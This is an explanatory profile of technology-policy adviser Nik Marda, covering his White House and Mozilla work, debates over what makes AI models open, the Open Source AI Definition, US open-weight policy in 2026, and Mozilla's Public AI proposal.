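# Nik Marda on openness, open-weight models and AI policy

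## Who is Nik Marda, and what has he worked on?

Nik Marda works on technology policy in the United States. He worked on it at the White House for two and a half years under President Biden, then became technical lead for AI governance at Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, and later managed a congressional campaign while teaching at two universities. His public work on AI mostly concerns what it means for an AI system to be open and why that matters, whether public institutions should build an alternative to commercial AI, and where governments should step in to prevent harm. He has rarely written about these questions alone. Two of his longer publications have sixteen and twenty authors, another has three, and Mozilla published the rest, so it can be hard to tell which views are his.

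### Stanford and the White House

Marda earned a bachelor's degree in political science and a master's in computer science at Stanford, both in 2021, according to The Stanford Daily. In a biography he wrote for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, he also mentions research in human-computer interaction, a Truman Scholarship (a federal award for students planning careers in public service) and a fellowship in digital services at the National Institutes of Health. He held several short jobs before his White House post. He consulted for Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, assisted with AI ethics at the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up to advise on AI and defence, and helped the Biden-Harris transition team with technology strategy.

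He joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) as a fellow, probably around mid-2021. He then became a policy advisor in its National AI Initiative Office, which coordinates federal work on AI, and later chief of staff of the Technology Division. The OSTP (2023) staff list for 2 October of that year shows a chief of staff for at least four other divisions and one for OSTP as a whole, so the title was less senior than it may sound. The list also shows Deirdre Mulligan, later his co-author, as Principal Deputy US Chief Technology Officer.

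Congress created OSTP in 1976 to advise the president on science and technology and to coordinate federal agencies' work in those fields. It is a small office, and the 2023 list has about 135 names, including interns and fellows. Its staff can bring agencies together, draft plans, ask the public for comments and put proposals to the president, but they cannot regulate companies or give orders to other agencies. Binding instructions to agencies come from the president, by executive order, or from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and management. The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* of October 2022, OSTP's best-known AI document of those years, set out principles without legal force. The rules on how agencies may use AI came from OMB.

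This division of labour affects what one can credit to Marda. Speaking to The Stanford Daily after he had left government, he praised OMB's draft rules as "quite forward leaning" and spoke of the systems that "we" think are riskier. He was talking as a former member of the administration, which is not evidence that he wrote the draft. The Social Science Research Council credits him with planning and overseeing the launch of several federal initiatives on AI, privacy and digital assets, and with earlier work on guardrails to protect civil and human rights. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, gives a similar list, with "civic tech" in place of AI. Neither institution names the initiatives, so one should not credit him with the Blueprint or Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI.

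The Knight Institute's biography does contain one larger claim, that Marda "chaired the committee developing the government's strategy on AI". It does not name the strategy. The obvious candidate is the National Artificial Intelligence Strategy that the administration announced it was developing in OSTP's *Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). That notice asked the public to help update national priorities on AI and gave people until 5 p.m. on 7 July 2023 to reply. The National Law Review listed its five topics:

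- rights, safety and national security
- equity and civil rights
- democracy and civic participation
- economic growth and jobs
- innovation in public services

The government seems never to have released a finished document under the strategy's name. Biden's executive order, signed less than four months after the deadline, covered much of the same ground, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. It is unclear whether the order took over the committee's work or the Biden administration ran out of time to finish the strategy.

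The strategy is easy to confuse with the updated plan for federal investment in AI research, which Inside Tech Media reported that OSTP released on 23 May 2023, the same day the White House announced the request for comments. In April 2025 NITRD (2025), the office that coordinates federal research on computing, asked the public how to rewrite that plan for the new administration. Marda's biographies do not connect him with the plan. Chairing the committee would have put him in the middle of a very broad policy discussion, but it is little evidence of which side he took.

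### Mozilla and after

No source gives the date Marda moved to Mozilla, but he was still on OSTP's staff list on 2 October 2023, and the earliest report the Mozilla Foundation lists under his name came out on 22 February 2024. According to the Social Science Research Council, his work at Mozilla dealt with how open source AI and public infrastructure could make it easier to build and use AI in the public interest.

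Marda had left Mozilla by the spring of 2025, so he spent between fifteen and nineteen months there. On 12 May 2025 he announced on Bluesky that he was becoming campaign manager for Jake Johnson, his former high-school maths teacher. MPR News' *Jake Johnson gives Democrats 260th U.S. House seat* (2026) reports that Johnson won Minnesota's 1st Congressional District by 317 votes after a hand recount, with state certification due on 8 December 2026. The Knight First Amendment Institute describes Marda as a campaign manager and an adjunct lecturer at Northwestern and Brown. There is no record yet of a post after the election.

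### What he has published, and in whose name

Marda gave his own views most clearly in a talk at Stanford Law School in early 2024, shortly after he left the White House. The Stanford Daily reported that he called a federal privacy law the "number one most important" thing Congress could do about AI, because using AI in practice comes down to collecting and using data. He hoped that law would be the American Data Privacy Protection Act, a 2022 bill that had already lapsed without a vote of the full House. He also wanted more money for ambitious projects to make AI safer and backed the CREATE AI Act, a bill to set up shared national computing and data for researchers.

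At the same event he asked his audience whether identifying turtles with facial recognition models was a risky use of computing power. According to the newspaper, his point was that people should consider a technology's practical application before judging it. This matters for regulation because a rule that covers every facial recognition system, or every system above some amount of computing power, will cover the turtle project along with police surveillance, while a rule based on how people use the system can treat them differently.

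His Bluesky posts are also personal, but seldom detailed. In March 2025 Marda publicised a statement by more than 100 researchers that AI can worsen bias and discrimination, and added that the last three US administrations had recognised this.

Marda's own views are harder to identify in the Mozilla publications. The Mozilla Foundation presents *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI* as a status update on "our 2020 paper", and *Public AI* sets out a vision of AI projects that create public goods, serve public purposes and are open to public use. Mozilla also published two posts on its company blog under his name alone. In one, he welcomes a new definition of open source AI on Mozilla's behalf, writing "we endorse it". He probably agreed with what he wrote for his employer, but colleagues and managers also shape an institution's position, and outsiders can't tell which sentences he would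 have put differently.

Two papers came out of the Columbia Convening, a series of meetings on openness in AI that Mozilla ran with Columbia University. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) has sixteen authors, including Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) has twenty, from organisations as different as Google DeepMind and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. Marda is not a lead author of either paper. Because people with such different interests all had to find the text acceptable, the papers are good evidence of what he was willing to support, but not of what he thinks most important.

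*A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay on where to intervene against harm from AI, is probably the closest thing to a full statement of Marda's own views. He wrote it with Mulligan and Victor Zhenyi Wang. The essay makes a single argument throughout, and each of its three authors is more responsible for that argument than one of twenty would be. By then, Marda also no longer spoke for the White House or Mozilla. The essay is undated, but it discusses the Central Texas floods of July 2025.

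| Date | Work | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2024 | *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI* | Mozilla |
| 27 March 2024 | *Technical Readout*, on the first Columbia Convening | Mozilla |
| May 2024 | *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* | Basdevant and colleagues, sixteen authors |
| 30 September 2024 | *Public AI* | Mozilla |
| Autumn 2024 | Blog posts on Public AI and on the open source AI definition | Marda, writing for Mozilla |
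| June 2025 | *A Different Approach to AI Safety* | François and colleagues, twenty authors |
| July 2025 or later | *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* | Mulligan, Marda and Wang, for the Knight Institute |

### Weights, models and the AI stack

Most of these works assume some knowledge of how developers build and release AI. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many uses. For example, the same language model may be used in a chatbot, a programming tool and a translation service. A model's weights are a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers train the model by adjusting the weights until its outputs come close to what they want.

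In a language model this works as follows. Software cuts the input into short pieces of text called tokens, represents them as numbers, and passes those through many layers of arithmetic in which the weights are the multipliers. The result is a score $z_i$, known as a logit, for every token $i$ that could come next. The software converts the scores into probabilities,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

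picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. Anyone who has the weights, the code that describes how the layers fit together and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

That is why so much of the policy debate is about who gets the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps them on its own servers and lets customers use the model over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. It may still keep the training data and code private, so "open-weight" means less openness than "open source". People still dispute what "open source" means for AI, which is why François and colleagues write "open" instead.

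A clinic that wants to turn recorded consultations into written notes in 2026 could use a closed or an open-weight model. If it uses a closed model, the consultations go to the developer's servers, and the developer can change the model without the clinic's consent. If it runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the recordings stay in the building and the model stays the same until the clinic changes it. The clinic can also train the model further on its own notes. But it has to find the computing power and put together its own safeguards. François and colleagues note that most closed models come with some safeguards built in, while people who build on open models face a new market of safety tools that duplicate one another and often do not work together. Safeguards matter here because research cited in the same paper found invented material in medical records made with speech-to-text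 tools, including racial commentary and treatments that never took place.

Access to the weights also affects how well outsiders can test a model. Suppose the clinic wants to know how reliably a model flags harmful text. A common measure, average precision, ranks the test items by the model's probability scores, from most to least likely to be harmful, and checks whether the harmful ones are near the top. François and colleagues point out that testers could not compute this measure for closed services such as GPT-4, which did not return the scores, and a "harmful" or "not harmful" label alone is not enough to rank the items. However, once a developer publishes the weights, it cannot recall the copies or stop somebody from training the safeguards out of them, which is a drawback for the developer and perhaps for everyone else.

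The model is one layer of what engineers call the AI stack, which also includes computing power, data, code, safeguards and the application people use. Different organisations often control different layers. The clinic might rent its chips from a cloud company, get the weights from a developer abroad and buy the note-taking application from a local supplier. In AI policy, the company that built the model is called the developer, and the clinic using it is called the deployer.

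Each layer can be open or closed regardless of the others. François and colleagues give two examples. The French company Mistral has a closed moderation service that can screen the output of open models. PAPILLON, an open tool, uses a model on the user's own computer to rewrite a question so that no private data reach the closed model that answers it.

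## What makes an AI model open, and why does he think openness matters?

Developers can open or close each layer of the AI stack separately, so two people can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it is open. In February 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought together more than 40 people from companies, research labs and civil society groups to work on this problem. Basdevant and colleagues, including Marda, published the resulting framework that May.

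### The Columbia framework

The framework splits a model into datasets, code and weights, each of which has its own parts. Datasets, for example, include the huge collection of text a language model first learns from, smaller sets that teach it particular tasks, and records of which answers people preferred. The model is part of a wider system, with the user interface and standing instructions above it and the chips and low-level software below. Each component can come with documentation, safeguards and a licence, and developers can be more or less open with those too.

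Basdevant and colleagues go through the components and list what people could do if the developer released each one. These are some of their main examples:

| Component | What releasing it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Pre-training data | Checking what the model learned from for bias, hate speech and low-quality text |
| Preference data | Seeing how the developer shaped the model's style and its approach to safety |
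| Evaluation data and prompts | Repeating the developer's tests and comparing models fairly |
| Training code | Retraining the model on other data, and studying how training choices affect what it memorises |
| Final weights | Running, adapting and auditing the model, and studying its internal workings |
| Weights saved during training | Studying how the model changes as it learns |
| Safeguard models and rules | Testing content moderation for weaknesses |
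| Licences | Knowing what one may legally do with the rest |

Some of the benefits depend on details that a developer might not think to publish. Spacing and punctuation in a test prompt can change a language model's score, so two teams using the same questions may get results they can't compare. Licences are often missing too. Research cited in the paper found that more than 70% of licences for popular datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share their work, were "Unspecified".

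The group deliberately set no minimum number of components that a developer must release. Other researchers had placed models on a scale from closed to open, or scored them, as a Radboud University project did with 13 criteria. But a start-up might be satisfied with public weights and secret data, while someone investigating copyright would rather have the data, and a single score would hide that difference. The drawback of the framework is that it gives lawmakers no threshold for deciding which models count as open. It also lists possible benefits without measuring or ranking them.

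### What an outsider can do with the weights

Suppose a recruitment agency uses an open-weight model to choose which applicants to interview, and the developer has kept the training data private. A researcher suspects that the model favours some names. She can download the weights, give the model pairs of CVs that differ only in the name, and ask it whether the agency should interview each applicant. With $z$ for the model's scores and $p$ for the probabilities it derives from them, its preference for "yes" over "no" is

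$$\log\frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{no}}} = z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}}.$$

Suppose that, counting only those two answers, the probability of "yes" is 81% with one name and 78% with the other. The preferences are then about 1.45 and 1.27, and she can see the gap by running the model once per CV. A closed service that returned only the more likely answer would give her "yes" both times. If it picked answers at random according to their probabilities, she would need about 2,800 answers per CV to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. The developer might also change the model before she finished.

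She can also use the weights to look inside the model. François and colleagues give the example of Gemma Scope, a set of tools that break a model's internal activity into features people can partly interpret. She can train the model further on corrected examples to shrink the gap, and other researchers can download the same weights and check her work.

However, she can't find out where the preference came from. Without the training data, she can't count how often each name appears next to particular jobs, or remove those passages, retrain the model and see whether the gap disappears. She also can't be sure that the model hadn't already seen her test CVs in training, or that the data contain no private records. Statistical methods for guessing whether a model learned from a particular text are unreliable. Even with the data, she would need the training code, and few researchers could afford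 to retrain a large model.

### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that has maintained the standard definition of open source software since 1998, did set requirements for open AI in its Open Source AI Definition, released in October 2024. Everyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system. The developer must provide the weights, the code for training and running the model, and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but does not have to publish the data. The recruitment agency's model would still fail because its developer has not described the training data.

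OSI volunteers tested the definition on existing models. *What's Open Source AI?*, an OSI page, lists five that passed: Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5. Meta's Llama 2 failed, while three others would probably have passed with different licences or legal terms.

People disagree about the data because they disagree about what "source code" means for AI. Programmers write source code, and a compiler turns it into a program that a computer can run. Basdevant and colleagues report that some developers see training as the equivalent of compiling, which would make the data part of the source. Others reply that people can modify a model by training its weights further, without seeing the original data. Both sides are partly right, because people need the original data to rebuild a model but not to modify it.

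Marda defended the OSI's choice, at least on behalf of his employer, Mozilla. In the Mozilla blog post *Celebrating an important step forward for open source AI*, he writes that sharing full datasets can be difficult in practice, and that the definition avoids disqualifying much AI development that is otherwise open source. He also wanted a clear standard to use against "openwashing", in which companies promote models as open source when they are not. A yes-or-no definition also helps regulators. The EU AI Act, for example, exempts the developers of some open source models from certain paperwork, so officials have to decide which models qualify.

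Marda calls the text a draft at one point, so he may have been writing before the final version came out. Mozilla also supported the final version. Ayah Bdeir, who led Mozilla's AI strategy, is on the Open Source Initiative's list of endorsers. In The New Stack's *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (2024), she defends the data rule as a stricter standard than many supposedly open source models meet.

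Critics thought the definition was much too weak. Kühn (2024), writing for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, objected that the public could not reproduce the scientific process of building these systems. In December 2024, Sam Johnston argued that Mozilla had contradicted its manifesto, which commits it to openness and transparency, according to a summary of his post in Best of AI's *A Forgotten Manifesto* (2024). In his view, without the training data, nobody can verify a model's fairness or security, and people have only a limited ability to study or change it.

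Johnston is right that outsiders need the training data to reproduce a model, but he goes too far on fairness. The researcher with the CVs could measure the model's bias without the data, although she could not explain it. A developer who followed the OSI's rule would also have to tell her a good deal about the data. Weights without the data can be useful even to the critics. *The Missing Third Leg*, a post on the OSI's forum signed "Sam" and probably by Johnston, describes transcribing all 18 of the OSI's public meetings on the definition with Whisper, an OpenAI model whose weights and code are public but whose training data are not.

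### How open could the data be?

In his post, Marda promised that Mozilla would try to make open datasets more common. Mozilla and EleutherAI, a non-profit AI lab, had already gathered 30 people for this purpose in June 2024. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) presented the results the following January. Marda is one of its 13 "top contributors", a tier below the four project leads, so he helped write it but did not lead it.

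They describe three tiers of openness for data:

- Replicable: the developer documents the sources and processing well enough for someone else to build a similar dataset.
- Open access: people can also download the dataset itself.
- Fully open: everything in the dataset also has a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share it.

These tiers make it easier to judge Marda's reason for not requiring data release. Pythia was trained on the Pile and OLMo on Dolma. Anyone could download both datasets, but much of the text in them had no open licence. Both models would have met a rule requiring downloadable data. They would not have met a rule requiring fully open data, and perhaps no other sizeable model would have either, since Baack and colleagues knew of none trained at a meaningful scale on open access and public domain data. So Marda had a good reason to oppose requiring fully open data,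 but a weaker one to oppose requiring downloadable data.

Developers who publish their data take a legal risk. *The Verge* and other outlets have covered a series of copyright lawsuits against AI companies. *Common Corpus* (2025), a paper on one large open dataset, reports that an anti-piracy group forced Books3, a collection of books inside the Pile, offline. Baack and colleagues write that companies commonly cite the threat of lawsuits as their reason for disclosing less.

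Using only openly licensed text avoids much of this risk, but finding such text is slow. A web page may link to an open licence that covers only one photograph, and software can't reliably identify which part of the page the licence applies to. The New York Public Library estimates that about 480,000 books published between 1929 and 1989 are out of copyright because nobody renewed their registration, but nobody has identified which ones. Google has scanned many old books but does not let people download all the public domain ones in bulk.

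The paper recommends that dataset builders keep the web address and licence of every document, publish their filtering code, explain their choices, and let people ask for their data to be removed. It also asks governments to help. The EU or public libraries could certify which works are in the public domain, some institutions and companies could be required to release data after a set period, and a "safe harbour" could give builders time to correct licensing mistakes before anyone sued them. The group admits that its goals conflict. If people can withdraw their data, later researchers may not be able to reproduce the original dataset, and if a great many do, open datasets will become less competitive.

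Training on openly licensed text has since become more realistic. In June 2025 EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, a dataset of public domain and openly licensed text, and two models trained on it, which performed about as well as Meta's first two generations of Llama at the same size. Those Llama models were about two years old by then, so the results were good evidence that the approach works, but not that it can match the best models. The debate over the definition has changed less, and two prominent critics, Amanda Brock and Bruce Perens, were still unconvinced a year after its release (FOSS Force, 2025).

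### The case for openness

Marda has never set out a full case for openness under his name alone. The closest he comes is an interview with Tech Brew (2024), still as a Mozilla employee, in which he described "increased consolidation and closed-ness in the AI ecosystem" and presented open, publicly minded projects as a way to respond. The publications he signed contain a longer argument, which has roughly four premises:

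1. Scrutiny: when more outsiders can examine AI systems, people find and fix more of their faults.
2. Access: people who could never afford to train a model can still build on one.
3. Competition: more organisations can offer AI products, which lowers prices and leaves less power with a few companies.
4. User control: people can keep their data private, adapt a model to their needs and decide when to change it.

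If these are true, and open release does not add so much misuse that it outweighs them, governments should generally support it.

Releasing the weights alone helps user control most, as in the example of the clinic, provided that the licence allows the use. Mozilla has made user control a large part of its case for openness since Marda left. Its 2026 strategy, *Owners, not renters*, warns of a future in which people rent intelligence from companies that can change the terms at any time. Releasing weights also improves access a lot, although large models need expensive chips, and Basdevant and colleagues acknowledge that openness does not remove this cost.

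The effect on competition is more mixed. A start-up can adapt an open-weight model or sell a service that runs it, but it can't build the next version from scratch without data, code and a lot of computing power. If the original developer stops publishing weights, the start-up is stuck with an ageing model. In its work on Public AI, Mozilla tries to work out whether public funding could change this.

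Weights alone fall furthest short when it comes to scrutiny. Supporters of openness often compare AI with software security. François and colleagues quote the US cybersecurity agency, which reports a general consensus among security experts that publishing security tools helps defenders more than it helps attackers, who often get the tools anyway. But nobody can read billions of weights line by line, as programmers read source code. In an essay on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026), Wang Zhiyuan argues that supporters of open weights have replaced the claim that "people can read it" with the claim that "people can test it". This seems only partly right to me, since tools like Gemma Scope let researchers see some of what happens inside a model, though they are far from a substitute for readable code.

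### US policy on open weights

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecoms and internet policy, published a report on open-weight models that Biden's executive order had requested. The NTIA advised the government not to restrict these models for now, but to gather evidence and be ready to act. In his post for Mozilla, Marda called this a "seminal report embracing openness". His description is more enthusiastic about openness than the report itself, since the NTIA thought there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

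President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open models more strongly. It described them as useful to start-ups that don't want to depend on one supplier, to businesses and agencies with data too sensitive to send to another company, and to academics who need weights and training data for rigorous experiments. It also gave a geopolitical reason, that open American models could become standards around the world. The administration left developers to decide whether to release their weights, and proposed to give start-ups and academics better access to computing power. Marda had left Mozilla by then, and seems not to have commented publicly on the plan or on the dispute that followed in 2026.

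That dispute was largely about China. Huxiu reports that in July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Chinese developers of stealing from closed American models, and threatened sanctions and a rule requiring US companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. The developers had allegedly used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Three days later, 25 organisations including Mozilla published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models, to pay for shared computing power and datasets, and to punish unlawful copying without banning distillation in general.

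The signers relied on the same four premises as Mozilla's earlier work. They conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified copies are hard to trace. They asked for less openness than the OSI does, since they did not ask developers to describe their training data. Many also had money at stake. Nvidia and Dell, for instance, sell hardware for running open models, and many start-ups want cheaper AI.

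Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing from the first list. OpenAI and Google later signed, but Anthropic is not on the longer list that Microsoft hosts. The letter had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

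The next day the White House showed AI companies its plan for reviewing advanced models before release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the voluntary review covered closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities but not American open-weight ones, though officials might review those later if their abilities improved sharply. The details are hard to check because, as Conner notes in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the government had still not published the framework by mid-October.

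Chinese models got a less friendly reception. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported in October that there was still no general ban, and described a mixture of procurement bans, technical defences against distillation and support for American competitors.

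In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, as the report's main examples. The committees found that no American open-weight model could compete on price and performance, so their first recommendation was to build an American alternative.

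They also warned that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests would miss. If so, public weights allow less scrutiny than the signers of the July letter suggest, and the same would apply to American models. A full description of the training data would give investigators more evidence, although a developer with something to hide could leave it out.

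## What is Public AI, and can it offset the power of a few companies?

An ordinary company could supply the American open-weight alternative that the House committees wanted. In September 2024, Marda had proposed something more ambitious, a network of AI projects that would give people an alternative to what the largest companies sell. He wrote *Public AI: Making AI Work for Everyone, by Everyone* with Jasmine Sun, then a colleague at Mozilla, and Mark Surman, Mozilla's president. Their names are listed alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who wrote most of it. Marda did explain the idea to reporters, and in Tech Brew's *Mozilla wants to start a conversation about who controls AI*, he traced part of it to his time at the White House, where he and his colleagues thought about how to use AI on large social problems.

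### Three goals for a project

Bertelsmann Stiftung (2025), a German foundation that compared several proposals for public AI, summarises the three goals in the Mozilla paper:

- Public goods: create open, shared resources at every layer of the AI stack.
- Public orientation: put the needs of people and communities first, especially those the market serves badly.
- Public use: apply AI in the public interest, especially where companies see no profit or where private development seems inappropriate.

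These goals are for a whole network of projects, but they can also be used to test a single one, such as Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of recorded speech. Volunteers read sentences aloud and check each other's recordings, and developers use the results to train speech software. The Paris Peace Forum's *Mozilla Common Voice* (2025) puts the collection at 30,000 hours from 750,000 people, in more than 140 languages. A health service could, for example, use it to build a phone line for speakers of a language that commercial tools handle poorly.

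| Layer | What the phone line might use | How it does on the three goals |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Chips rented from a cloud company | Not a public good, and the cloud company sets the price |
| Data | Common Voice recordings | A public good, which speakers of the language helped to make |
| Code | Free software for training speech models | A public good |
| Model | Whisper, trained further on the recordings | A public good if the health service publishes the new weights |
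| Safeguards | Tests for misheard symptoms, written with local nurses | Public orientation, and a public good if others can use the tests |
| Application | A free line for medical questions | Public use |

The phone line does well on most layers but still depends on a cloud company. A call centre could take the same recordings and model and use them to score how fast its staff talk. The recordings would be as much of a public good as before, but the application would have neither public orientation nor public use. Marda, Sun and Surman list three risks to their plan, one of which is that people might build public goods that don't serve the public. The other two are that the projects run out of money or come to depend too much on governments.

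They have recommendations for nearly everyone. Governments should pay for open infrastructure and research, favour public AI when they buy software, offer financial incentives, enforce antitrust law and protect workers. Developers should work together on open models that can compete with private ones. The public should suggest uses, contribute data and try the products. Companies should release models and tools as open source, according to The Decoder's *Mozilla wants to build an AI ecosystem that serves the public good*, and charities should provide funding. Marda told Tech Brew that people too often talk as if one group alone could shape public AI. But with so many groups involved, it's hard to tell what should come first. Bertelsmann Stiftung also objects that the plan lacks concrete ways to reduce dependence on the companies that already control much of the stack.

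### The argument from concentration

The case for Public AI begins with the cost of building a large model. *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI*, a Mozilla report that Marda co-wrote with Surman, Bdeir and colleagues, warned in February 2024 that the specialised chips could cost up to $30,000 each and that a model like GPT-4 needed thousands of them. At that price, 10,000 chips would cost $300 million, excluding electricity and staff. The report asked governments to fund computing power for public research and local start-ups.

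Start-ups that can't afford their own data centres often buy computing from the large cloud companies, which also invest in them. Bertelsmann Stiftung cites an estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google provided two-thirds of the $27 billion that young AI companies raised in 2023. Some of that money returned to the investors as payment for computing. So a new AI company may compete with a cloud company that is also its supplier and part-owner.

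Surman and colleagues argue from experience in other industries that competition makes products cheaper and safer. Their argument is more convincing on price than on safety. The Public AI Network, a coalition that published its own proposal a month before Mozilla's, complains that AI companies cut corners because they are racing one another. More competitors could make this worse. The network hopes that public developers would set high standards, which governments could then require of everyone.

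Marda focuses on uses of AI that companies neglect. In the Economic Security Project's *New Research Offers Blueprint to Build Public AI* (2024), he says many useful applications aren't being pursued at scale because they can't make a profit. Mozilla's *Creating a public counterpoint for AI* (2024) gives three examples: detecting illegal mines, helping citizens deliberate about policy, and matching cancer patients to clinical trials.

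A little algebra makes the problem clearer. Let $B$ be an application's total benefit to society, $C$ its cost, and $s$ the share of the benefit that a company can charge for. The application is worth building if $B > C$, but a company makes a profit only if $sB > C$. Companies will therefore neglect every application for which

$$C < B < \frac{C}{s}.$$

Suppose software that finds illegal mines costs 2 million dollars to build and prevents 10 million dollars of damage, but the villages downstream can pay for only 5% of that benefit. A company that built it would take in 500,000 dollars and lose 1.5 million. If free models, shared data and subsidised computing cut the cost to 400,000 dollars, a company would make a profit of 100,000 dollars and might build it.

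However, a government could pay an existing company to find the mines, so this doesn't prove that anyone needs a separate public AI ecosystem. The argument for public models and public computers also depends on the claim that relying on a few suppliers is dangerous, because they might raise prices, withdraw a service or neglect customers who bring in little money. Mozilla makes both claims in its slogan that society can't rely on a few companies to build everything it needs and "can't afford the risk that they won't".

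How much pressure the companies already face also matters. Surman (2026), in *Mozilla President*, cites research by the investment firm a16z and OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models. Open models' share of the text processed through OpenRouter grew from 1–2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% by mid-2025. Their share of the whole market is probably lower, since OpenRouter's users are unusually willing to switch. But closed models clearly had competition, and most of the leading open-weight models came from other companies.

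Governments could also tackle concentration directly. The Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group, wants competition authorities to block mergers, cancel restrictive partnerships and break up dominant firms. Antitrust cases could weaken a monopoly but wouldn't pay for the mine detector, which is a good reason for Mozilla to recommend both antitrust action and Public AI.

### Buses, letters and browsers

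Mozilla compares Public AI to buses, the postal service, public broadcasting and nonprofit browsers, all of which exist alongside commercial services.

The postal service is the best comparison for unprofitable uses of AI. SHIFT's *Building Public AI* (2024), a podcast episode with Marda, begins with the fact that people can mail a letter anywhere in the United States, even where delivering it makes no commercial sense. But the US Postal Service has a legal duty to serve the whole country and a legal monopoly on most letters to help pay for this, while Mozilla's proposal gives Public AI no such duty or monopoly.

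Public broadcasters operate alongside commercial channels and offer programs those channels might not make. They also show the risk of relying on governments for money. In July 2025 Congress cancelled about $1.1 billion that it had already approved for American public broadcasting. A public AI lab with a single government funder could lose its money just as quickly.

According to Mozilla's 2026 strategy, Firefox cut Internet Explorer's share of the browser market from 95% to 55% within a few years. This is the best evidence that a nonprofit can put pressure on a very rich company, although some of the decline probably came after Google launched Chrome in 2008. Firefox made the web more competitive for a while, but Chrome then became dominant and Firefox fell to a small share. Google has also long provided most of Mozilla's revenue through a search deal.

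The costs are also different. Once Mozilla has written Firefox, an extra user costs it almost nothing, because the browser runs on the user's own computer. Small AI models that work on a laptop are much more like Firefox, but a large model needs expensive chips every time someone asks it a question. Tan, Vincent and colleagues conclude in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that publishing models is not enough, and that public institutions also have to help run, adapt and oversee them.

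### Public AI and open-weight models

The Public AI Network (2024) has a stricter definition than Mozilla. It credits the phrase "Public AI" to the writers Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, and it sets three minimum requirements:

- Public access: everyone can use essential AI tools free or at cost.
- Public accountability: the public has ultimate control over how people develop the systems.
- Permanent public goods: the projects have lasting funding, and nobody can take their results into private ownership.

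Common Voice does well on access. It would probably fail on accountability, because volunteers contribute the recordings but Mozilla runs the project. Its permanence depends on Mozilla's finances. Common Voice fits Mozilla's own definition of Public AI much more easily.

The two groups also see the state's role differently. The network wants the state to lead, though it does not insist on state ownership. Marda, Sun and Surman want neither large companies nor national governments to be able to decide AI's future alone. Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal give the state the largest role in a third proposal, which the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator released alongside Mozilla's. They want a publicly owned and operated AI stack, and rules for private AI companies like those for electricity suppliers.

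Under any of these definitions, publishing a model's weights does not make it public AI. A company can publish weights to help sell something else. Bertelsmann Stiftung describes a business strategy in which a firm keeps a monopoly on one layer of the stack and encourages competition on the others. For instance, free models help a company that sells chips because they increase demand for chips. Open weights can therefore increase competition in the market for models while reducing it in the market for chips.

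The foundation's own test for Public AI is who controls it. Because an open model can serve purely private ends and a closed system can serve public ones, the foundation also requires some form of public oversight, funding or production. An essay published by the AI Now Institute applies the same idea to grants, arguing that governments that pay for open source AI should demand open licences and public governance in return. These conditions would help with a problem that open weights don't solve. The health service can keep using Whisper as long as it likes, but it has no say in whether OpenAI releases another version or which languages that version will handle well.

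### A billion against hundreds of billions

The obvious objection to Public AI is that it is far too small. When Mozilla launched the proposal, it said nonprofit labs were putting nearly $1 billion into open source AI, while hundreds of billions of dollars were going into private AI. Even if the private total were only $200 billion, the nonprofit money would be about half a percent of it. The Decoder reports the paper's more exact estimate of more than $850 million over five years for public AI labs, including the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle, Kyutai in France and AI Singapore.

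That is about half of the $1.6 billion that one estimate puts on the computing infrastructure of DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for building models cheaply. It would also have covered ChatGPT's reported 2023 running cost of $700,000 a day for a little over three years, with nothing left for training new models.

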